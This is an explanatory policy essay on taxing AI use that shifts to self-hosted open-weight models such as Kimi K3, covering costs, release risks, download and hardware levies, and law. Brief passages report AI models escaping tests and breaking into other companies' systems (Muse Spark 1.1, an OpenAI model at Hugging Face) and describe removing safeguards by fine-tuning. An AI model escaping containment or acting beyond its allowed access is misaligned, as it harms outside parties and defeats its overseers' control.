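The strongest open models are much harder to run. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights later that month. Kimi K3 ranked third on one widely used index when it came out, and Moonshot acknowledged in its launch post that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

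K3 is a "mixture of experts" model. It contains 896 sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only 16 of them, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This saves a lot of computation but very little memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded in case the next token uses different ones.

Yotta Labs (2026), which sells computing power, puts the file at 1.56 terabytes, about eleven times the size of the engineering firm's model. It recommends roughly two terabytes of graphics memory, spread over several machines. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, calculates that just holding the weights would take 19 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 11 of the larger H200s. It reports a recommended minimum of eight of the newer B300 chips, and several servers for commercial use.

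Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run K3. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) puts the hardware's cost at more than 17 million yuan (about $2.4m) and its power draw at nearly 45 kilowatts. Hosted access to K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at launch.

By a rough calculation, self-hosting K3 saves money only if a firm would otherwise spend more than about $1m a year on hosted access, enough for about 67 billion output tokens. The $2.4m of hardware and its electricity cost about $640,000 a year if the machines last four years and power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Two engineers at $200,000 each bring the total to just over $1m, before cooling and repairs. 快刀青衣 expects a small or medium-sized company's hosted bill to be thousands or tens of thousands of yuan a month, or less than about $14,000.

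A firm could lower the threshold by starting with eight newer chips or by renting machines only when it needs them, but it would still need people to keep the model running. Taboga similarly says that open models in general require chips, specialist staff, testing and monitoring. He describes the customers who can turn published weights into a working service as "an important but small subset" of those who buy AI. Even Moonshot ran short of computing power within days of announcing K3 and temporarily stopped taking new subscribers.

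Hosted K3 was also cheaper than its closed rivals, though by less than the difference in token prices. Taboga reports that running a standard set of evaluations cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Claude Fable 5. K3 used about 130 million output tokens on the evaluations, roughly twice the median for other models. A customer can therefore get a cheaper alternative to a closed model without buying any hardware, and T can tax that purchase.

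The firms most likely to self-host a model like K3 are those with very heavy, steady use and those that can't send their data outside their own systems. There may be few of them, but each could matter to the tax authority. A bank that moved $20m a year of hosted use onto its own servers would reduce T's revenue by $2m a year.

### Country T's missing $130m

None of this evidence gives the share of AI use that a real country's levy would miss. The figures for Country T are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

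| How people in Country T use AI | Yearly value at hosted prices | Levy if T could tax it all | Levy T collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models from domestic providers | $6bn | $600m | $600m |
| Open models that domestic clouds host for pay | $1.2bn | $120m | $120m |
| Services hosted abroad | $1.5bn | $150m | $150m, through the border adjustment |
| Open models that firms host themselves | $1bn | $100m | $0 |
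| Models on personal devices | $0.3bn | $30m | $0 |
| Total | $10bn | $1bn | $870m |

T collects $0.87bn and misses $0.13bn on the $1.3bn of self-run use. Without the border adjustment, it would collect $0.72bn and miss $0.28bn, so the adjustment recovers a little more than half of the revenue T would otherwise miss. These figures assume that the levy doesn't change how anyone uses AI.

The $1bn for self-hosting by firms is the least certain number in the table, because there is little data to compare it with. T would lose $60m in total if it were $0.3bn, and $330m if it were $3bn. The $1.2bn for hosted open models is easier to check. It is a sixth of what people in T spend on domestic hosted services, whereas open models earned roughly 5% of revenue on OpenRouter in 2025. That makes T's figure look high for 2025, though open models' share has grown a lot since then.

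Valuing everything at hosted prices also understates how much work the self-run models do. At average OpenRouter prices from 2025, $1.3bn would buy about 5.7 quadrillion tokens from open models, while the $6bn that people in T spend on closed models would buy about 3.2 quadrillion. The share of T's AI use that escapes the levy is 13% when measured in money, but could easily be more than a third when measured in tokens.

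The share of risk that escapes could also be different. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases that didn't yet include them. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. All six would make up less than 1/200,000 of T's $1.3bn of self-run use, but they could do far more damage than a year of summarising meetings. Someone who runs a model privately can also remove its safeguards, which is harder with a hosted service. On the other hand, most of the $1.3bn could be harmless office work, in which case T would lose revenue but still tax most of the risk.

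## Should openly released models be taxed at all?

Country T misses out on $130m a year in tax from models that people run themselves, but a corrective tax should apply only where there is harm to correct. If free models do outsiders more good than harm, T may be right not to tax them.

Economists treat a benefit to third parties as a negative harm. Suppose publishing a model is expected to do other people $30m of harm and $50m of good, and the developer neither pays for the harm nor earns anything from the good. The correct policy is then a $20m subsidy. If the harm is $80m instead, the correct policy is a $30m tax. Nobody has reliable figures for the harms or the benefits, but there is a fair amount of evidence about what they include.

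### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that hosts a model can watch for signs of misuse, close an abuser's account and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even a fix for a known flaw reaches only the users who choose to install it. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open models and so has little reason to exaggerate the risks.

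Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a downloaded copy keeps this training. However, Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can undo it, and that users can weaken it by accident when they adapt a model to their own data. One skilled person can also remove the safeguards and publish the altered copy. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data works better because nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never acquired, though a user can still supply the missing information.

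MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make a dangerous virus, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that the answer would have worked or gone beyond what is in a textbook. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models as of February, but warned that this is not evidence of safety.

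Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since few others have the hardware to run and retrain a model the size of Kimi K3. This hardware barrier offers some protection, but only temporarily if home computers can run models of similar ability a year later.

The US government has a voluntary safety review for new models, which apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy argues that it should include them because their ordinary use carries the same foreseeable risks. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason for that to exempt it from the same testing.

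A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless if anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them (training them further on new examples). That is true, but a provider that sells fine-tuning can see who is doing this and stop them. Tse and colleagues answer the objection better by proposing that developers try to break their own safeguards before release and test what the model can do without them.

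### Benefits that the developer doesn't collect

Open models had powerful advocates in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese ones. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. It had 235 by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights increase competition, lower costs and let customers keep control of their data. They added that outside researchers can find flaws in open models, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

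The startup accelerator Y Combinator had sent its own letter two days earlier with 178 other founders and companies. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, reports that the signatories cited a survey in which nearly half of founders used open-weight models in their products. That share is well above the 20–30% that Martin Casado gave for startups pitching to a16z, but the survey covered founders in the coalition's own network. The startups warned that losing access to foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence". According to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*, one founder expected a ban to kill hundreds of companies.

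Most of these advocates stood to gain. Forlini notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and that Replit, a software company that signed, wants cheaper models to build on. OpenAI sells closed models but signed later, perhaps because it fears the government will decide which models companies may offer. Schnapper-Casteras, who also opposes a ban, is general counsel at a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

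Dario Amodei has the opposite commercial interest, since his company sells closed models. Yet in his response for Anthropic, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees that open weights expand access and, for some uses, strengthen competition. He disputes the claim that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He worries that an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a biological weapon, while a defence would take years.

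The strongest recent example on the defenders' side, though only one case, comes from Hugging Face. In July a closed, experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Schnapper-Casteras recounts that closed, hosted models blocked the forensic work, so Hugging Face's staff ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines instead.

These benefits don't all justify a tax exemption. A startup that saves $1m by running an open model keeps that money and considers it when deciding how much to use the model, so the case for taxing that use is the same as for a closed model. But the developer gets none of the $1m when deciding whether to publish, so a tax on publishing could easily stop a release whose benefits to other people would have far outweighed its harm.

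When a free model forces down the price of a closed one, the gain to society comes from new customers. Suppose a month of access to a closed model costs $40 to supply, and competition from a free model cuts its price from $100 to $50. Existing customers each save $50, but the seller loses the same amount, so this transfer leaves society no better off. Someone who values the service at $70 now buys it and is $20 better off, while the seller makes $10. If that extra month of use does $10 of expected harm to others, the total gain falls from $30 to $20.

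Developers also benefit from releasing models openly. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes open release as often a competitive move to cut costs or enter price-sensitive markets. Moonshot, for example, sells hosted access to Kimi K3, which it also gives away. But a popular model probably benefits its developer much less than it benefits everyone else, which is a reason to be wary of taxing release.

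A government could go further and subsidise the use of open models, but this might backfire. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents an economic model in which a small subsidy to a business that uses an AI model can lead the developer to raise its licence fee by more than the subsidy and make the AI model less open. The result depends on the developer charging a fee, so it applies more to partly open models than to free ones.

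### Marginal risk

An attacker who can't get one model can often use another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

Suppose criminals in T commit $100m of fraud a year with AI. A developer publishes a new model, and many of the criminals switch to it. They now commit $103m of fraud a year, $40m of it with the new model. The release has added only $3m of harm, because the other $37m would have happened anyway.

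How dangerous an open release looks depends on which models it is compared with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) reports how gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025, scored on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but two Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss-120b, so people could already download that level of help.

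Tse and colleagues warn that risk can build up over successive releases even when each one looks acceptable on its own. A tax handles this better than a pass-or-fail rule. If a regulator approves any release that adds less than $5m of harm, ten releases that add $3m each will all pass and add $30m of harm in total. A tax equal to the marginal harm would charge each developer $3m, or $30m altogether.

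Someone would first have to measure the $3m, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't compare a new model systematically with what was already available.

The usual comparison with carbon also fails for marginal risk. Sammet and Wale proposed a tax on training large models, based on model size and the amount of data. A reader replied that a thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one, whereas the first developer to reach a new level of capability adds far more risk than those who follow. A tax on marginal harm would therefore charge the first open model with a dangerous ability heavily and later ones very little. This would give developers a reason to wait for someone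 else to go first. If the ability is truly dangerous, that delay could help by giving defenders time to prepare.

### Charging for the release or for the use

In the fraud example, the release causes $3m of harm, but criminals' use of all models causes $103m. To reduce the $3m, a government has to influence the developer, but to reduce the $103m it has to influence the criminals, whichever model they use. A low marginal risk can therefore justify not taxing the release without justifying an exemption for the use that follows.

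If the harm comes from releasing a model, a charge per use is the wrong instrument. Suppose that publishing the model raises the chance of a $10bn attack by one in a thousand, for an expected harm of $10m. The expected harm is the same however many drawings the engineering firm checks with the model. Charging the firm would make honest work more expensive, and the attacker is unlikely to report any use to the tax office. The developer has to face the charge before publication, while it can still decide not to publish.

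If harm grows with use, a charge on release has the same fault as a charge per imported file, because neither rises with use. If errors, spam and similar problems cause $10 of harm per $100 of use, a $1m charge on release would be ten times too high for a model with $1m of use, which causes $100,000 of harm, and a hundred times too low for one with $1bn of use, which causes $100m.

Faivre and Cen make the same distinction. They would tax close to the customer when harm rises with use, and close to production when the harm is hard to reverse. Their example of irreversible harm is the unrestricted availability of frontier models without safeguards.

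| Harm | What makes it grow | What to charge |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, spam and other side effects of everyday use | Each additional use | Use, at the same rate for open and closed models |
| An attack that no available model could support before | Publication of the weights | The developer, before publication |
| Fraud that criminals can already commit with other models | Criminals' total use | Use, though criminals who run their own models won't report it |

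Country T's levy is a charge on use. Extending it to the missing $1.3bn would address the everyday side effects but do little about fraud and almost nothing about a newly possible attack. Even a well-designed charge on release might not prevent such an attack, because a developer that underestimates the danger could pay and publish anyway. A regulator of the kind Guerreiro and colleagues preferred could refuse permission, but only before the weights were public.

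Z.AI voluntarily staged the release of its GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got hosted access, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Epoch AI found that the same model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks. The staged release may have given defenders some time, but it did not remove this ability from the published weights. How much harm the release added depends on whether attackers could already get the same help elsewhere.

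### Who should get an exemption?

Mark Cuban, an American investor, proposed a US token tax in May 2026 that would deliberately leave this gap open. Digital Today reports that he would charge commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens and expects to raise about $10bn a year at first. He would exempt open-source models and anything people run on their own devices, to avoid holding back innovation. His main aim is to reduce companies' electricity use, so he did not base the exemption on the risks of open models.

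Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, objected that the tax would make foreign models more attractive and lead the government to track all AI use. The exemption for personal devices partly addresses the second objection, since the government would not need to monitor what people run at home.

Another argument for exempting open models from a flat charge per token is that it would raise their prices by a much larger percentage. At OpenRouter's average prices for mid-2025, a charge of 50 cents per million tokens would add 27% to the cost of a closed model but more than triple the cost of an open one. A percentage levy like T's avoids this problem.

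If T exempted everything that runs on personal devices, it would give up $30m that it isn't collecting anyway. Exempting all open models, including those that companies host for pay, would cost T the $120m it now collects from domestic clouds, plus any part of the $150m from foreign services that comes from open models. A bank would then owe nothing whether it rented an open model or ran one itself. This is more consistent than the present rule, but it leaves more of the harm from everyday use untaxed.

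Faivre and Cen suggest in passing that a tax aimed at harms driven by profit could exempt open-weight models. This makes sense if the harm comes from a company's efforts to sell more AI and the company earns nothing from the model. Moonshot wouldn't qualify, because it earns money from Kimi K3. The reasoning also doesn't apply to the danger from an unguarded frontier model, which is the same whether or not anyone profits from it.

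The EU's AI Act has a narrower exemption, which covers paperwork rather than tax. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of free and open-source models need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model, and developers outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. All developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption applies only if the licence allows free use, modification and distribution. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that developers lose it if they restrict a model to research or require an extra licence above a certain number of users.

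The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents, even if the weights are free. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each token of data. A model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active weights would therefore pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3, while a model with 8 billion weights would need about 200 trillion.

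T could copy this idea by exempting weaker open models and charging developers for releasing the strongest ones. But the EU's reason for the exemption doesn't apply to a tax, because publishing a model's weights and instructions can partly replace the missing documents but doesn't pay for the harm the model causes.

The threshold would also be hard to maintain. Faivre and Cen warn that size thresholds are brittle and encourage developers to stay just below them. Small models also keep getting better, so a fixed limit on training would exempt more capable models every year. The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A tax authority would need a similar power, and the technical staff to use it before the weights were public.

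## Could downloads or the sites that host models be taxed?

Country T could charge a fixed sum for each model download and make the website that delivers the file collect the charge. This internal charge would fit most trade commitments, as long as T treated foreign and domestic models alike. T would still have to find out who downloads what, set a sensible amount and stop people from getting the same file elsewhere.

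### How weights spread

Developers usually publish their models on a hub such as Hugging Face, an American company, or ModelScope, which belongs to Alibaba. Mirror sites keep copies of what the hubs offer. People can also share models through peer-to-peer programs such as BitTorrent, which let downloaders supply pieces of a file to each other, so no central site has to store it. In 2023, someone put Meta's first Llama model on BitTorrent about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. The French company Mistral released its first model later that year by posting a BitTorrent link.

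Many of the files in circulation are versions that users have compressed, fine-tuned or merged with other models, then published under new names. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which worked with the House's China committee to investigate American companies' use of Chinese models, found these derivatives much harder to trace than physical equipment. For example, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. According to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

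### What a hub knows about a downloader

When the engineering firm downloads its model, the hub can record the time, the file and the internet address that requested it. If the employee has signed in, the hub also has an account name and an email address. Many models require no account, and the internet address may belong to a cloud company or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else. The hub can't record how many servers the firm copies the file to, or whether anyone runs it.

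To collect a charge, the hub would have to check who its users are and where they live. Just Security warns that export controls on open models would require similar identity checks, "destroying the core of open access".

Even companies with paying customers may not know enough about them. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to two of its closed models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). T would need to know only where a user is, which is easier to establish than nationality. But a hub usually knows far less about an anonymous visitor than Anthropic knows about a subscriber.

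### Charging $130 a download

Suppose people and firms in T download models a million times a year. To recover the missing $130m, T would have to charge $130 per download, whether the downloader is a student or a company with thousands of chips.

The charge would be trivial for a large company. Airbnb told the House committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that one of them summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, or about 91 million a year. If Airbnb were in T and downloaded a new copy every year, it would pay about $1.40 per million summaries.

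The number of downloads would also fall once each one cost $130. Many are repeat downloads by automated software tests, and firms could easily avoid the repeats by keeping a copy of the model. If that halved the number of downloads, T would have to charge $260 for each one to raise the same amount. The charge would not apply to any model that people in T had downloaded before it began.

### Charging by size or training compute

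A charge that rises with the model's size would be fairer to the student. The average model in the Hugging Face download study had about 20 billion weights. If downloads in T have the same average, a charge of $6.50 per billion weights would raise $130m. The table compares this charge with the flat charge for three invented users, and with what they would owe if T could apply its 10% levy to their use.

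| User | Yearly use at hosted prices | 10% levy | Flat charge | Charge by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with an 8-billion-weight model | $20 | $2 | $130 | $52 |
| Engineering firm with a 70-billion-weight model | $50,000 | $5,000 | $130 | $455 |
| Bank with Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion weights) | $20m | $2m | $130 | $18,200 |

The charge by size is closer to the levy in all three cases, but the student still pays 26 times too much and the bank pays less than 1% of what it should.

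T would also have to decide which weights count. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token, and if T counted only those, the bank's charge would fall to $676. If T charged by the gigabyte instead, compressing a model would reduce the charge.

T could instead base the charge on training compute, measured in arithmetic operations as in the EU's systemic-risk threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, training an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Fine-tuning it on another 100 million tokens takes about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup>, or 1/150,000 as many. If T counted only the latest round of training, anyone could publish a lightly altered copy that incurred almost no charge. Counting the original training too would require someone to establish where each model came from, which Anysphere's customers couldn't easily do.

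### Why the app-store rule doesn't work for hubs

Tax authorities already make online platforms collect tax for thousands of small foreign sellers. When someone in the EU buys an app, the law generally treats the app store as if it had bought the app from the developer and resold it, so the store owes the VAT. On a $100 app with a 20% VAT, the store takes $120 from the customer, sends $20 to the tax authority, keeps its commission and passes the rest to the developer. Since 2021, a similar rule has made online marketplaces liable for VAT on many goods from sellers outside the EU.

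An app store can't avoid this liability if it authorises the payment or the delivery, or sets the general terms of the sale. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the rule in 2023, in a case brought by the company that runs the subscription site OnlyFans.

A hub also delivers files and sets terms for using its site, so T could write a law that treated it as the supplier. But a 20% tax on a free download would still raise nothing. If T instead charged the hub $130 per download, the hub would have no customer payment to take the tax from. It would have to pay up to $130m a year itself or start charging users, which would require accounts and location checks. A hub with few paying customers in T would probably find it cheaper to block downloads there.

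### Taxing the hub's revenue or registering developers

Hubs earn some money, mainly by selling companies extra features, storage and computing power. Suppose a hub earns $10m a year from customers in T. A 10% levy on this would raise $1m, less than 1% of the missing $130m, and recovering the full amount would require a rate of 1,300%. Some of the $10m may also come from hosted AI use that T already taxes. The hub's paying customers would bear the cost of the levy, while firms that only download free models would contribute nothing.

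T could instead require developers to register a model and pay a fee before anyone could lawfully distribute it in T. Such a fee could address harm from the release itself, but it is a poor way of recovering revenue from everyday use. Raising $130m equally from the 851,000 models in the Hugging Face study would require a fee of about $153 per model. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model would probably not pay that to reach users in another country.

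If T limited the fee to 100 leading models, it would have to charge $1.3m for each. Moonshot might pay to register Kimi K3 if T would otherwise bar it from selling hosted access there. A developer that sells nothing in T would have much less to lose by ignoring the fee.

T would also have to decide whether derivatives need their own registration. A US Senate proposal covers any model "substantially derived" from a restricted one through fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation (training on another model's outputs), according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). T could borrow this definition, but it would still need a way to recognise such models.

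### Blocking untaxed copies

These charges would have little effect if people could easily get the same weights from a site that didn't collect them. T could order internet providers to block such sites, as many countries do with sites that distribute pirated films. Because web traffic is encrypted, a provider can usually see which site a customer visits but not which file they download. To block one untaxed model, it would therefore have to block the whole hub, including the registered models and research data on it.

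Blocking a site that hosts models does not necessarily cut off access to them. Hugging Face has been unreachable from mainland China since 2023 without a VPN or similar tool, but developers there can still get many of the same models from mirrors and from ModelScope. China has a much more elaborate system for blocking websites than most countries would accept.

T could require hubs inside the country to screen their files. Hubs could recognise exact copies by their file hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises companies to record these hashes in an inventory of the models they use. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so checking hashes wouldn't catch compressed or fine-tuned copies.

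The 2026 American debate about restricting Chinese models did little to solve these problems. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This would pressure cloud companies and hubs with American operations, but it wouldn't stop people from sharing files with each other. In his Atlantic Council article, Schnapper-Casteras asked how a ban would apply to a company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a version improved by an American startup, or a derivative hosted in Europe, and a tax law would have to answer the same questions.

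### Export controls and published software

Export controls are the most developed body of law on moving technology across borders, but US rules largely exempt anything already public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules exclude widely disseminated software. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, warned that this exemption might not cover AI models and that posting one online could count as exporting it. It asked for the exemption to accommodate AI models.

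A January 2025 rule would have restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights but exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

These controls also apply to what leaves the United States, while T wants to control what comes in. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government might put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named. A listing does not seem to block American access to a company's technology, although *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes it as a way to do so. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face nevertheless used the company's GLM 5.2 model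 to investigate the July break-in.

Restrictions on imports face a different legal obstacle. The president can limit many foreign transactions in an emergency, but the law that grants this power excludes "informational materials". In 2020, federal judges cited this exclusion as one reason for blocking an attempt to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok.

Congress later avoided the problem by passing a law specifically about TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. App stores and hosting companies faced fines of up to $5,000 per user if they kept distributing the app while it remained under Chinese control. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores for almost a month, even though the president had said he would delay enforcement. A similar law could make large hubs drop untaxed models, but copies already downloaded would keep working. TikTok is different because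 it depends on its owner's servers, so the owner can switch it off for people who already have the app.

China's government is better placed than T to limit the supply, because it can reach Chinese developers before they publish. In October it proposed restrictions on exports of some advanced AI models, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). If it applied these restrictions to open weights, T's users might never be able to download future Chinese models for free, though existing ones would remain available.

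### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a fee on publishing weights could also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts have treated source code as speech in several cases because people use it to communicate ideas. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they mainly instruct machines. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to be treated as "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they consist of.

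Rozenshtein's distinction is more persuasive for the file itself, since nobody can read an idea in a list of billions of numbers. But a restriction on weights could also prevent people from expressing ideas with the model. Because it remains unsettled whether weights are speech, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

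A tax can violate free speech even if it doesn't prohibit anything. In 1983, the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers because it singled out the press. If weights count as speech, a special fee for publishing them could face the same challenge. A general tax on software would be easier to defend, but if it were a percentage of the price, it would raise nothing from free models. T may have different constitutional rules, but many of the hubs and developers it wants to charge are in the United States.

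### What the United States had adopted by December 2026

By early December 2026, the United States had restricted government use of Chinese open models but had not banned them in general. A Department of Homeland Security order, dated July and made public in October, prohibits federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products. It also requires them to remove any they already have, along with other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. The Pentagon barred Alibaba and Baidu from defence contracts starting 30 June, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026).

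Congress was considering broader restrictions. A House bill introduced in October, H.R. 10670, would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on them. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would ban the Defense Department from using models from Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, or derivatives of those models. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Neither H.R. 10670 nor the Senate provision appears to have become law by early December.

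In November, the House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations also include an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product. This would help a government identify models like the one inside Composer 2 in the software it buys. T's tax authority could use such a list too, though the list wouldn't show how much anyone used each model.

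### Large firms might obey anyway

T may not need to block every untaxed copy, because large firms have auditors and legal departments and usually avoid unlawful sources. Restrictions on government use can also influence private companies. In The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026), experts said the ban could affect which models software firms and cloud companies choose. Zhou expects a similar effect on firms that serve the government or work in regulated industries. A software company that wants federal customers may find it simpler to avoid DeepSeek than to maintain two versions of its product.

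These are predictions, but some large firms already have the procedures they would need to comply. DoorDash, an American food delivery company, told the House committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. If DoorDash were in T and downloaded one model from each family, it would owe $3,250 under the flat charge. Those computing and operating costs total at least $125,000, so it would probably pay the charge and carry on as before.

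That is good for compliance, but a tax on downloads would raise very little money. Suppose 2,000 large firms account for $800m of the $1bn of AI use that firms in T host themselves. The 10% levy on that $800m would be $80m. If each firm downloaded ten models a year and paid the flat charge on all of them, T would collect $2.6m. A ban on a model can work on firms that obey the law, because they stop using the model, but a download tax would undercharge them even if they paid it in full.

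## Could the hardware that runs the models be taxed?

A model file costs almost nothing to copy, but it has to run on chips, which are much easier to tax. They are physical goods with a price, most countries import them, and few companies make the most powerful ones. Nvidia designs most of the chips in AI data centres, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. The engineering firm in Country T downloaded its model without a sale or a price, but when it buys a server to run the model, the invoice records a sale, a price and a buyer in T.

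T would probably charge an excise, an internal tax on a particular product, rather than a customs duty. Many countries have promised each other zero duties on computers and chips under the WTO's Information Technology Agreement. An excise that treats domestic and imported chips alike does not break that promise, and customs officers can still collect it on imports.

### Accelerators, gaming cards and phones

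Accelerators are chips built for the heavy arithmetic of AI. The recommended hardware for Kimi K3 has 64 accelerators and costs about $2.4m, or $37,500 per accelerator including its share of the surrounding equipment. At that price nearly all buyers are companies, universities and governments, so T could require suppliers to report every sale. The records might also help T find firms that host their own models. Most buyers want accelerators for AI, though some want them for weather forecasting or physics.

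Graphics cards do arithmetic similar to the kind needed to run AI models, but most people who buy one for a home computer want to play games. Laptops and phones can run small models too. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Albrecht (2026) asks whether a tax on computing would cover a card drawing a video game or a phone correcting someone's spelling. Albrecht expects any legal definition to be either so narrow that firms relabel their computing to avoid the tax, or so broad that it covers everything with a processor.

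The engineering firm could easily avoid a levy on accelerators alone. Its model has 70 billion weights, which compress to about 35 gigabytes and fit on two gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If T also taxes gaming cards, people who never run a model will pay the tax too.

### How a 2% levy becomes a 20% levy

Suppose people and firms in T spend $6.5bn a year on hardware that can run useful models. Companies that sell AI services spend $5.85bn of that, and self-hosting firms and individuals spend the other $0.65bn. A 2% levy on all of it would raise $130m, exactly the amount T is missing.

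However, 90% of that money, or $117m, would come from companies whose services T already taxes. These companies sell $7.2bn of hosted services a year in T and already pay $720m in tax on them. The extra $117m would raise their total charge to about 11.6% of sales, while foreign services would still be taxed at 10% through the border adjustment. An operator could get the lower rate by moving its machines abroad. The new levy is meant to reach self-hosters and individuals, but they would pay only $13m.

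To avoid charging the operators twice, T could give them a credit for the hardware levy. The levy would then fall on only $0.65bn of hardware, so T would need a rate of 20% to raise $130m. At that rate, the operators would pay $1.17bn a year in levy on their chips before claiming it back. This is more than the $720m they owe on their sales, so T couldn't credit all of it against that tax. It would have to pay large cash refunds or let them buy chips tax-free.

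Tax-free purchases would need policing. An operator could buy accelerators without the levy, use them for three years and then sell them to firms that host their own models. Many cloud companies also rent out bare machines on which customers run whatever they like. The same chip might serve paying users of a hosted model and a bank that hosts its own model on the same day, and only the first use qualifies for the credit.

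The 20% levy would also fall unevenly on self-hosters. The table spreads it over four years, the assumed life of the hardware, and compares it with the cost of a 10% levy on use. The bank here needs five 64-chip clusters to run $20m worth of Kimi K3 a year.

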